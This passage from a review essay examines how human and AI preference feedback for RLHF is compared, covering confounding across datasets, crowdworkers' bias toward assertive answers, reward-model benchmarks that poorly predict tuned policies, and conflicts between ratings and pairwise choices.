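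Even if existing datasets differed in tidier ways, there would be too few scores to estimate every effect. Six feedback properties with two options each would have six separate effects and 15 possible interactions between pairs (expert judges might help only on hard prompts, for instance). Adding a baseline makes 22 unknowns, and Ivison and colleagues had 14 scores.

The same ambiguity affects their explanations for particular results. Tuning on Chatbot Arena data cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 release and to 58.1 with the 2024 one. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers prefer more toxic answers. They may be right, but the volunteers also write the prompts, and part of the safety score depends on refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones that look similar. If volunteers voted against needless refusals, a model could learn to refuse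 too little without anyone having preferred a toxic answer. Training with PPO on the 2023 data lowered the safety score only to 79.4, so about half of the drop with that release depended on the algorithm.

They also found that AI-generated datasets generally beat those with human judgements. Their closest thing to a matched test was AlpacaFarm, which has one version with human verdicts and one with GPT-4's. The GPT-4 version scored 56.9 and the human version 56.2, but the GPT-4 version had twice as many pairs, and both scores were close to the untuned model's 56.8. So there is little reason to attribute UltraFeedback's lead over the human datasets to its AI judge.

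They also conclude that it helps to rate aspects of an answer, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, separately and then average the ratings. The two datasets built this way did well for their size. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, almost matched HH-RLHF, with 158,530. UltraFeedback allows a closer check because it contains both separate and overall ratings. Separate ratings gave a score of 61.0, and overall ratings gave 60.3. Even with overall ratings, UltraFeedback beat every other dataset, so separate ratings can explain only a small part of its lead.

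In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the instructions to an AI judge while keeping the prompts and the number of pairs fixed. Adding detailed guidelines for each task lowered the tuned model's average score by 0.9 points. Detailed guidelines differ from separate ratings, so both results could hold. But someone who had seen only the comparison across datasets might well have expected more detailed judging to help.

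Ivison and colleagues also split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the answers. Models trained on the strong, middling and weak groups scored 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4's verdicts mattered more than the quality of the answers. But GPT-4 had judged all three groups, so the comparison cannot show how much its verdicts mattered.

A developer choosing among public datasets should still consult these studies. But they don't settle which features of the best-performing dataset to copy when collecting a new one.

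### Verdicts as the results of an experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the problem in the terms that statisticians use for medical trials. The treatment is the prompt together with the two answers, and the outcome is the verdict. A judge would have some verdict on every possible item, but the dataset contains only verdicts on the items that the judge saw. To be useful on new text, a reward model must predict the missing ones. This is possible if

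$$E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L \mid X = x,\ Y = y,\ Y' = y']$$

where $L$ is the verdict on prompt $x$ with answers $y$ and $y'$. The left side is the average verdict if everyone judged this item, and the right side is the average among the people who actually did.

Three conditions together guarantee that the two sides are equal. First, the recorded verdict must be the one the judge would give on that item. Second, there must be no confounding, meaning that the items judges see must be unrelated to their tastes. Third, every item must have some chance of appearing in the data. This third condition is called positivity, or overlap when it has to hold for each kind of judge.

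No dataset contains every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the third condition to features of texts, such as topic, tone, length and truthfulness. If these features include everything that affects the verdict, and every combination of them occurs in the data, verdicts on old texts can predict verdicts on new texts with the same features.

Their example of confounding involves medical experts who write their own prompts. Experts ask about specialised topics, so they get answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than other people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 experts and 1,000 other people each choose between a technical and a plain answer:

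| | Specialised questions | Everyday questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who chose the technical answer | 80% of 800 | 50% of 200 | 74% |
| Others who chose the technical answer | 70% of 200 | 40% of 800 | 46% |

Overall, the experts chose the technical answer 28 percentage points more often. But on questions of the same kind, the difference was only 10 points, and the rest arose because experts ask more specialised questions. Statistical adjustment recovers the 10-point difference by comparing choices on the same kind of question. It works here because the kind of question was recorded and both groups asked both kinds.

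Now suppose the experts had asked only specialised questions and the others only everyday ones. The data would contain just two figures, 80% and 40%. The 40-point difference could come entirely from expertise, entirely from the questions or from any mixture of the two. Statistical software might still estimate how much each contributed, but that estimate would come from an assumption the analyst had added, and more data of the same kind would not help.

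### When properties rarely or never occur apart

Adjustment can also work badly when two properties sometimes occur apart. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback's ratings for truthfulness and for following instructions. They replaced the original verdicts with a known rule that scored each answer as a quarter of its truthfulness rating plus three quarters of its rating for following instructions. They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs. The correlation between an answer's advantage in truthfulness and its advantage in following instructions was zero in the first set and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the others. The reward models were trained only on the texts and the verdicts.

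The researchers tested each reward model on new pairs like those in its training set. They also tested it on pairs where the two qualities conflicted, so that one answer was more truthful and the other followed the instructions better:

| Correlation in the training set | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar pairs | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on conflicting pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

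When one answer is better in both respects, it wins however much weight each quality has. Only conflicting pairs show which quality counts for more, and they become scarce as the correlation $\rho$ rises. If the differences follow a bell curve, the share of conflicting pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The share of pairs that could teach a model how to weigh the two qualities is 50% when the correlation between them is 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The training set with a correlation of 0.9 would therefore contain only about 2,150 such pairs. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, so this is a practical problem for one of the most widely used datasets.

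Conflicting pairs are harder even at a correlation of 0, which accounts for about half of the gap between the two rows at 0.9. The rest of the gap is still substantial, and a developer could easily miss it because accuracy on similar pairs fell by less than two points. The experiment used an artificial rule instead of human judges and did not tune a policy, so it does not show how much worse a finished model would be.

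A second experiment included complete confounding. In HH-RLHF, answers to ordinary requests were judged only on helpfulness, and answers to attempts to provoke bad behaviour only on harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version to which other researchers had added synthetic verdicts for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of answers to a provocation. They could then vary how many of these combinations the training data contained.

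They compared a simple reward model with a more elaborate one, which was trained to keep a second network from predicting the criterion. This was meant to stop the reward model from relying on the kind of prompt. When 10% of the training pairs had an unusual combination, the elaborate model judged 58.9% of such test pairs correctly and the simple one 55.9%. When training included no unusual combinations, and so no overlap, this advantage disappeared. The elaborate model scored 53.5% and the simple one 54.9%, both close to guessing. Accuracy on the usual combinations hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the failure.

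The same reasoning applies to comparisons between whole datasets, where the treatment is a way of collecting feedback and the outcome is the tuned model's score. Researchers can adjust for some differences between datasets. Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets down to adjust for size, and a researcher could use the task labels from Djuhera and colleagues to compare equal numbers of maths pairs. But nobody can adjust for the judges' training or instructions where the developers never published them. Some properties also always occur together in the 14 datasets. In the two datasets from the web, people wrote the answers and the verdicts came from readers' upvotes on public posts. In the others, models wrote the answers and the verdicts came from other sources, such as hired judges, GPT-4 or visitors to Chatbot Arena. No analysis of the 14 scores can therefore separate the effect of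 upvotes from that of human-written answers.

Combining datasets might still help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that data from several settings can sometimes make up for gaps in any one of them, though they leave this for future work. A pattern that holds across many datasets with different judges and prompts is less likely to be an accident of one dataset. The datasets would still need to differ in ways that fill each other's gaps.

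They mainly recommend changing how researchers collect the data. Randomly assigning prompts and answers to a representative group of judges would break the link between people's tastes and what they see. Researchers could also generate pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, or ask judges for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) offers some support for asking for reasons, though only in simulated robot tasks. Written reasons helped a reward model separate the features that caused a preference from those that only accompanied it, even when 75% of the pairs had no reason. For datasets A and B, the equivalent would be to show B's prompts and answers to A's judges, which means paying for new verdicts.

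## By what measure would one kind of feedback count as better?

Suppose a research team did pay A's judges to compare B's answers, then tuned one model on the new verdicts and another on the old ones. The team would still need a way to decide which verdicts were better. It could use at least five measures:

| Measure | What the team needs | What could raise the score misleadingly |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among judges | Several verdicts on the same pairs | A shared bias, such as a taste for long answers |
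| Agreement with experts or known answers | Expert time, or questions with checkable answers | Leaving out questions that are hard to check |
| Reward-model accuracy on a benchmark | A trained reward model and a public test | A stronger network underneath the reward model |
| Win rate of the tuned policy | A tuned policy and people to compare its answers | A style that the evaluators happen to like |
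| Factual accuracy or safety of the tuned policy | A tuned policy and separate tests | Short or vague answers that make fewer claims |

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that in principle only the quality of the tuned model matters. But measuring it means tuning and evaluating a new model for every kind of feedback, which is slow and expensive, so researchers may be tempted to measure agreement or reward-model accuracy instead. This can mislead them, because the five measures can rank the same kinds of feedback in opposite orders.

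### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people's overall ratings reflect the errors in an answer. They had several language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, needless refusal or false statements. The groups had to be separate because looking for errors changes how people rate. When the second group also gave overall ratings, these followed the errors more closely than the first group's.

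Six of the ten kinds of error helped predict the first group's ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less. The error marks were not fully reliable either. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these down for irrelevance. They also marked more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor first impression seems to have affected everything else they marked.

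In a second experiment, the researchers changed how confident the answers sounded. A hidden instruction told the models to respond cautiously and uncertainly, or authoritatively and persuasively. (Two further instructions made the language simpler or more complex.) One group of crowdworkers again gave overall ratings and another marked errors, while a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. With refusals left out, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

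| Style of answer | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers were the most accurate according to the crowdworkers' marks and the least accurate according to the researchers'. In answers written with no instruction about style, the crowdworkers marked errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. In assertive answers, they marked errors less than a tenth as often.

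The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% is roughly two extra answers and could be chance. They also acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. Merging the marks may explain part of the gap with the crowdworkers, because the usual rule was to take the most common of four, which hides an error that only one person noticed. Even so, a gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is hard to explain unless people trust a confident tone.

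The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably did little of this. They earned 60 pence for marking errors in a pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. The usual test of such marks is whether annotators agree, and in the first experiment their chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. But people can agree that an answer contains no errors because they all missed the same ones.

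Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, even though different people rated them. For complexity and quality it was 0.53. The researchers point out that the direction of the effect is unclear, since good answers may simply sound more confident. The hidden instructions provide a little evidence that tone affects ratings, because asking for assertiveness raised the quality ratings slightly and asking for caution produced the lowest ones. But some cautious answers deserved a low rating. One model's cautious answer to a question about making sloe gin contained a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and described ordinary gin instead.

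The researchers also found that Llama 2, which Meta had tuned with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Tuning a model to win the approval of hurried judges can make its answers more convincing without making them more correct.

### Using the same kind of judge twice

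If judges have a bias, letting the same kind of judge evaluate the tuned model will hide it. Suppose a hurried panel and a careful panel each supply feedback for tuning a copy of the same policy. Careful judges score answers on quality alone, while hurried judges score them on quality plus 0.8 times assertiveness. The hurried panel's feedback raises quality by 0.2 and assertiveness by 1, and the careful panel's feedback raises quality by 0.6 and leaves assertiveness alone. With these invented numbers, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the following win rates against the starting policy:

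| Who evaluates | Model tuned on hurried feedback | Model tuned on careful feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried judges | 73% | 65% |
| Careful judges | 55% | 65% |

If a study used only hurried judges, hurried feedback would appear better, by 73% to 65%. Most of the apparent gain from tuning on that feedback came from the model sounding more confident, but some of the gain was real, which makes the wrong conclusion harder to notice.

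Using new people for the evaluation solves only part of the problem. Ratings from held-out judges in the InstructGPT study showed that the model had not merely learned the quirks of the individuals who trained it. But if people hired from the same platform and given the same few minutes per item share a bias toward confident answers, a new group of them will have it too.

Frick and colleagues' experiment shows how a similar overlap can arise in a careful study. They had nine reward models each score the same 128,000 answers written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. From these scores they built nine sets of preference pairs and used DPO to tune a copy of the Llama model on each set. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the tuned models' answers. The researchers wanted to know which low-compute test of a reward model would have predicted those votes. The best single predictor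 was accuracy on earlier votes from the same site, ahead of accuracy on questions with checkable answers.

This result is useful to someone who wants to please visitors to Chatbot Arena. It is weaker evidence that human votes are the better test of a reward model in general, because visitors to the same website cast both the earlier votes used in the test and the final votes it was meant to predict. When the researchers adjusted the final votes for the style of the answers, the earlier votes became slightly less predictive, while the checkable questions remained as predictive as before. A shared taste in style may therefore explain some of the match between the earlier and final votes, though apparently not much.

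Automatic evaluation can be circular too. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do the same job, scoring text as a stand-in for human judgement, and share the same weaknesses. But Gehrmann advises against using one in place of the other because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tuning favours any answer that scores well, even for bad reasons, and scoring the answers again with the same measure cannot reveal which ones those are.

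Questions with known answers avoid this circularity, but they cover only part of what people want from a model. A maths test can show whether feedback from careful judges produced a more accurate model than feedback from hurried ones, but not whether the model explains things at the right level.

### Accurate reward models and worse policies

Reward-model accuracy seems to avoid these difficulties, since measuring it requires no tuned policy or new judges. A benchmark for reward models is a collection of prompts, each with answers that its makers have already sorted into better and worse. RewardBench, the first widely used one, has two answers for each prompt, and the reward model should score the better one higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety. For most prompts, the reward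 model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) explain why a high score need not lead to a good policy. They call the problem objective mismatch, a term from an older branch of reinforcement learning in which software learns to predict how its surroundings will respond, then uses the predictions to choose its actions. Training makes the predictions accurate on average, but the goal is for the actions to succeed. A driving program could predict a car's movements almost perfectly on straight roads and still crash because its few errors all occur on icy bends.

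In RLHF, developers measure the reward model by its accuracy on stored human comparisons, the tuning by the reward model's score, and the finished policy by its usefulness or its performance on tests. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the next. A reward model might predict 75% of the stored comparisons correctly, but tuning then produces new answers and moves the policy towards the highest-scoring ones, including any that the reward model scores too highly. DPO reduces the problem by merging the reward model with the policy. But as Lambert and Calandra note, developers still have to choose the preference data and the final evaluation, and these may not match.

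Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Misjudging two answers that the policy would never write does no harm, but slightly over-rewarding bulleted lists can change thousands of answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes this argument formally and shows that some mistakes can even help training. It proposes versions of accuracy that account for the harm a mistake does. These usually predicted the tuned model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, as Wu's swapped labels showed.

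Malik and colleagues tested how well their own reward model benchmark predicts results. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Among nine reward models used to tune a policy with PPO, however, a higher benchmark score made almost no difference. Their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the tuned policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on a set of standard tests, up from 54.1 before tuning.

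Four of these runs bear directly on the comparison of feedback. The reward models started from the same network and had the same training settings, but they learned from different preference data:

| Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu mix, another run | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Skywork mix | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
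| Both mixes | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

The Skywork data look about six points better than the Tulu data on the benchmark, but worse on both measures of the answers users would see. The differences after PPO are small, and the PPO prompts came from the Tulu mix, which favoured the Tulu data. These caveats apply less to the best-of-16 results, where the gap was about four points and the prompts came from ordinary tests of maths, coding and similar skills.

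A benchmark score also depends on the network that learns from the feedback. When the researchers trained a reward model on the same Tulu data but started from a different version of Llama, its benchmark score rose to 69.4. The policy tuned with it reached only 56.4. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, produced a policy that scored 54.5, barely better than before tuning. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy. The same human verdicts can therefore look good or bad depending on which model the reward model starts from.

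Other experiments also suggest that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to the quality of the model tuned with it. Among the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues tested, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with lower human ratings of the tuned models. People rated four of the nine tuned models slightly below the untuned one, though within the margin of error. All nine reward models were strong, however, which makes any correlation among them less certain. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that higher RewardBench scores did not always mean better chat results after RLHF. Tuning with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much steadier. Better benchmarks may predict the results of tuning more reliably. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports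 that its scores, based on individual users' preferences, track the quality of tuned models much more closely than those of other benchmarks.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The two had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks, including 87.9% and 88.5% on a version of RewardBench 2. The researchers then used each one to tune the same 8-billion-parameter policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed.

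Lai and colleagues think the difference came from the reasons behind the reward models' verdicts. In their illustration, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone who froze during a presentation, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy tuned on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points and learn nothing about sympathy. Among correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, the reasons failed to match a reference explanation 20% of the time for the reward model that worked and 37% for the one that failed. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two reward models also differed in size and training. Another AI model wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, and a stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

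These results limit what we can learn from studies of feedback that stop at the reward model. Stiennon, Nakano and their colleagues gained a point or two of accuracy by doubling their comparisons, but that gain might have produced a noticeably better policy or one that nobody could distinguish from the original.

### Three reasons for asking people

Even a perfect test of the tuned policy would require a standard for what the policy should do. Coyne argues that the right standard depends on why the developer is asking people for feedback, and distinguishes three roles for judges.

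Under the extension model, judges stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. The InstructGPT team took this view when it wrote that it was aligning the language model to its own researchers' preferences. It also tested applicants for the judging work partly on how often they agreed with the researchers. If the designers think a judge got a case wrong, they have no reason to let the verdict stand.

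Under the evidence model, judges tell the designers something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. Coyne puts the work of Bai and colleagues at Anthropic under this model because they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

Under the authority model, a verdict counts because of who gave it, whether or not it is also correct. The judges act like a small legislature. Coyne thinks they could have this authority only if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the designers had agreed to be guided by them. One example of this approach is jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a developer choose which groups decide the model's verdict, and in what proportions.

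Each role implies a different test of good feedback. It also changes what a developer should make of a disagreement, such as 60% of judges calling an answer offensive and 40% calling it acceptable:

| Role of the judges | Feedback is good if | Agreement among judges is | A 60–40 split is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | It matches what the designers would have said | A useful check | Mostly noise |
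| Evidence about facts | It matches the truth | A useful check | Mostly noise |
| Evidence about a community's views | It reproduces the spread of those views | Misleading | The answer itself |
| Authority | A representative panel gave it through a fair procedure | Misleading | A dispute to settle by a fair rule |

The ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected could pass one of these tests and fail another. They were poor evidence about facts, since the crowdworkers missed most of the errors. They would also fail as an extension of the researchers' judgement, because the researchers saw errors that the crowdworkers did not. But they might be good evidence of what ordinary users like, because people did prefer assertive answers. The authority model gives no clear result, because one could say either that the panel had the right to prefer confident answers or that people who haven't noticed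 an error can't have decided to accept it.

The same step in collecting feedback can therefore help or harm, depending on the aim. Removing judges who often disagree with the designers improves feedback meant to extend the designers' views, but it distorts feedback meant to show what the public thinks, especially since people from different backgrounds may rate the same answer differently. Coyne finds such conflicts between aims in real projects. Bai and colleagues, for instance, relied on their crowdworkers' own understanding of harm, but also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which mixed the researchers' views into the feedback.

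Unclear instructions can cause a similar problem. The InstructGPT judges had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told by whose standard. One judge might have tried to guess OpenAI's policy while another gave a personal opinion. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement is often low in RLHF studies. If so, some disagreement that looks like careless judging comes from judges answering different questions. This is still a conjecture, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions change judges' approach to their task.

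So no kind of feedback can be best for every purpose. Coyne recommends collecting feedback on factual accuracy from people with relevant knowledge, on offensiveness from a representative sample, on tone from judges who follow the designers' wishes, and on political controversies from a panel with real authority. Kinds of feedback are easiest to compare on factual accuracy, because the standard doesn't depend on any panel's tastes. To compare them on tone, researchers would first have to specify whose taste counts.

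The tuned model still has to give a single answer, so somebody must decide how to weigh a correct dose against a tactless tone. Coyne does not say what the weights should be, but points out that the same three options apply: the designers could set them, look for evidence about them or let a representative panel decide.

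## Does the form of the judgement matter?

A judge who knows whose standard to apply can still give a judgement in several forms. The judge could score the two answers about stale bread, choose between them, cross out the sentence about dry air, or write a paragraph explaining what is wrong with that sentence. To learn whether the extra detail improves a model, researchers need several forms of judgement on the same answers, which public datasets rarely contain.

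### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

NVIDIA researchers came closest to a matched comparison. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, set three conditions for a fair test:

- The prompts and answers must be identical.
- Judges must have given each form of feedback for the purpose it serves, so that nobody computes preferences from ratings afterwards.
- The data must be of high quality, because noise could hide any difference between the forms.

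Judges hired through Scale AI read a prompt and two answers, and rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. Then they chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. Usually three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even these three verdicts were far apart, then another 22% where the average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

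Every reward model started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For ratings, the loss was the squared difference between the predicted rating and the judges' rating. For preferences, the researchers tried three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss. In the formulas below, $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, and $m$ is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. The last two columns give the loss when judges called the chosen answer "much better":

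| Version | Loss | Model favours the chosen answer by 1 | Model favours the rejected answer by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $-\ln \sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.31 | 3.05 |
| Margin | $-\ln \sigma(\Delta - m)$ | 2.13 | 6.00 |
| Weighted | $-m \ln \sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.94 | 9.15 |

The margin version, which Meta had used for Llama 2, uses the strength of the judges' preference to set how far apart the two responses' scores should be. A model that orders the pair correctly still incurs a large loss if the gap is smaller than that. The weighted version has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times, and does not require a gap of any particular size.

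To use the written justifications, the researchers trained a model to write out a comparison of the two answers and finish by naming the better one. They tested all the models on RewardBench, averaging accuracy over its four categories:

| What the reward model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Plain preferences | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
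| Preferences with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Written justifications | 88.1 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and preferences work about equally well, as long as the loss uses everything the judges recorded. This is a reasonable reading of the table, but there are several reasons for caution.

The judges rated both answers and then chose between them in the same task, so the experiment did not compare two independent forms of judgement. Someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to choose the second, and the strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The judges had also considered five separate qualities before choosing, which someone asked only for a choice might not do.

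The cleaning also removed many of the pairs for which the form of the judgement might matter most. It raised chance-corrected agreement on the preferences from 0.49 to 0.88. When the researchers put back the 10% of pairs with widely spread verdicts, the score of their combined method fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and it fell to 92.3 when they also used every verdict instead of the three most similar. These changes are about as large as the difference between plain and weighted preferences.

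The amounts of training also differed. The ratings models were trained for two passes over HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 prompts, while the preference models were trained for only one pass over the 6,766 pairs because further passes made them overfit. Part of this difference comes from the form of the judgement, since a preference model learns nothing from a tied pair, while a ratings model can still learn from two responses that are both rated 3.

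The researchers report no repeated training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown. They tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four saved versions of each model and reported the best RewardBench score, so they used the same test to select models and to measure them. One of their side experiments gives a rough idea of the noise. Removing 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench changed the combined method's score from 93.7 to 93.3, which they regard as a small difference. If a 0.4-point difference is small, the 0.3-point gap between helpfulness ratings and weighted preferences is no evidence that ratings are better.

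The gain of 1.2 points from weighting preferences by strength is harder to dismiss, but it almost disappeared in the tuned policies. The researchers trained policies using DPO with all three versions of the loss and tested them on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, two sets of prompts on which GPT-4 judges the answers. The weighted version scored 41.0 on AlpacaEval, against 40.4 for the plain version, and 52.9 on Arena Hard, against 52.8. The standard error on AlpacaEval was about 1.7, which is larger than the 0.6-point difference there.

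Another experiment with policies did find a difference. The researchers used DPO on pairs computed from the helpfulness ratings and compared this with DPO on the judges' own choices. The computed pairs gave 32.6 on AlpacaEval and 47.7 on Arena Hard, while the choices gave 40.4 and 52.8. This supports the researchers' condition that each form should be collected for its purpose. One likely reason for the difference is that ratings are coarse. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, judges still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But the untuned model scored 38.1 on AlpacaEval and 55.7 on Arena Hard, so even the direct choices improved only the AlpacaEval score.

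*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, calls RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models. Some of these models score above 95% on it, and some of its questions contain clues to the correct answer. In the maths section, for instance, the correct and incorrect solutions present their final answers in different formats.

### How much better?

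A choice between two responses does not record how much better one is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method using only such choices can always find the preferred model, however many choices it has. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better style on two others. Counting wins favours B by two to one. But if the correction is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6.

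The Bradley–Terry model estimates how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they choose it. This would make an obvious spelling mistake look as bad as dangerous medical advice, because nearly everyone would choose the answer without the flaw in either case. Most datasets also have only one verdict on each pair, so they don't show how often people would choose each answer.

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask judges how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five judges gave these amounts for over 25,000 pairs. The researchers divided each judge's amounts by that judge's own spread, to allow for people who name larger sums, and fitted the reward model to the amounts:

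$$\left(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} - w\right)^2$$

where $w$ is the amount. Like the ratings loss, this penalises a predicted gap that is too large as well as one that is too small. A three-step scale captures much less of the difference. In the example, "much better" would count for 3 and each "slightly better" for 1, so A would win by only 3 to 2.

The theorem shows that training on choices can lead to the wrong model, but not that it often does. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that real training involves such trade-offs. During a DPO run, the loss rose on 27% of the prompts they tracked while falling overall. They also report better benchmark results, including on Arena Hard, when they trained on the amounts. However, nobody paid these amounts, and a judge's stated price for a better poem may not mean much. A model trained on amounts also predicted new amounts with 56%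 less squared error than one trained on choices, but this is weak evidence because only the model trained on amounts had learned their scale.

### When ratings and choices contradict each other

Ratings and choices agreed closely in HelpSteer2, where the same people gave both, but much less in *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), where different groups gave each. In that experiment, 13 Mechanical Turk workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers merged three of the four judgements. They then converted the ratings to choices, counting equal ratings as a tie.

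The two forms gave different results for about 60% of 500 pairs. Most of these were cases where one form gave a tie and the other a winner:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both forms gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One form gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The forms gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

The 60% figure exaggerates the conflict in one way, since a tie hardly contradicts a narrow win. But when both forms produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. The two forms agreed on 40.6% of pairs, which is not much better than the 33% expected by chance from unrelated verdicts with the same shares of ties and wins.

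The ratings and choices came from different people, so the form of the judgement may not be the only cause of the conflict between them. An individual worker's choices agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even counting a tie on one side as half an agreement, so two groups who had both made choices would also have contradicted each other fairly often. In the researchers' parallel experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both ratings and choices, which matched on 42% of 42,000 pairs. The conflict can therefore arise without a change of judge. However, the model also declared many ties, and by the same calculation 38% would have matched by chance.

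Judges may look for different things when they rate answers than when they compare them. In one case, the workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the workers who rated them marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions. Ratings and comparisons also conflicted more often when the two answers were close in quality. All the answers came from one 7-billion-parameter model, so many pairs were probably close, whereas HelpSteer2 had removed pairs without a clear winner. Form may matter little on clear pairs and quite a lot on close ones, which would fit both results.

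Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and on its choices. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers, and had people compare the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. The gains in win rate over the untuned model depended on how those people gave their verdicts:

| How people evaluated the answers | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on choices |
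|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The researchers conclude that each form of evaluation favours models trained on the same form. The evidence is weaker for ratings, because a difference of 0.7 points on 553 prompts could easily be chance. A study that evaluated models only by choices would have found training on choices clearly better, and one that used only ratings would have found no real difference. Since human evaluators usually choose between answers, studies of tuned models may be biased towards training on choices.

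Simpler designs change only the scale or simulate the feedback. Ali and colleagues used a five-point scale and a binary one, and other researchers have simulated six types of feedback.

### Written reasons

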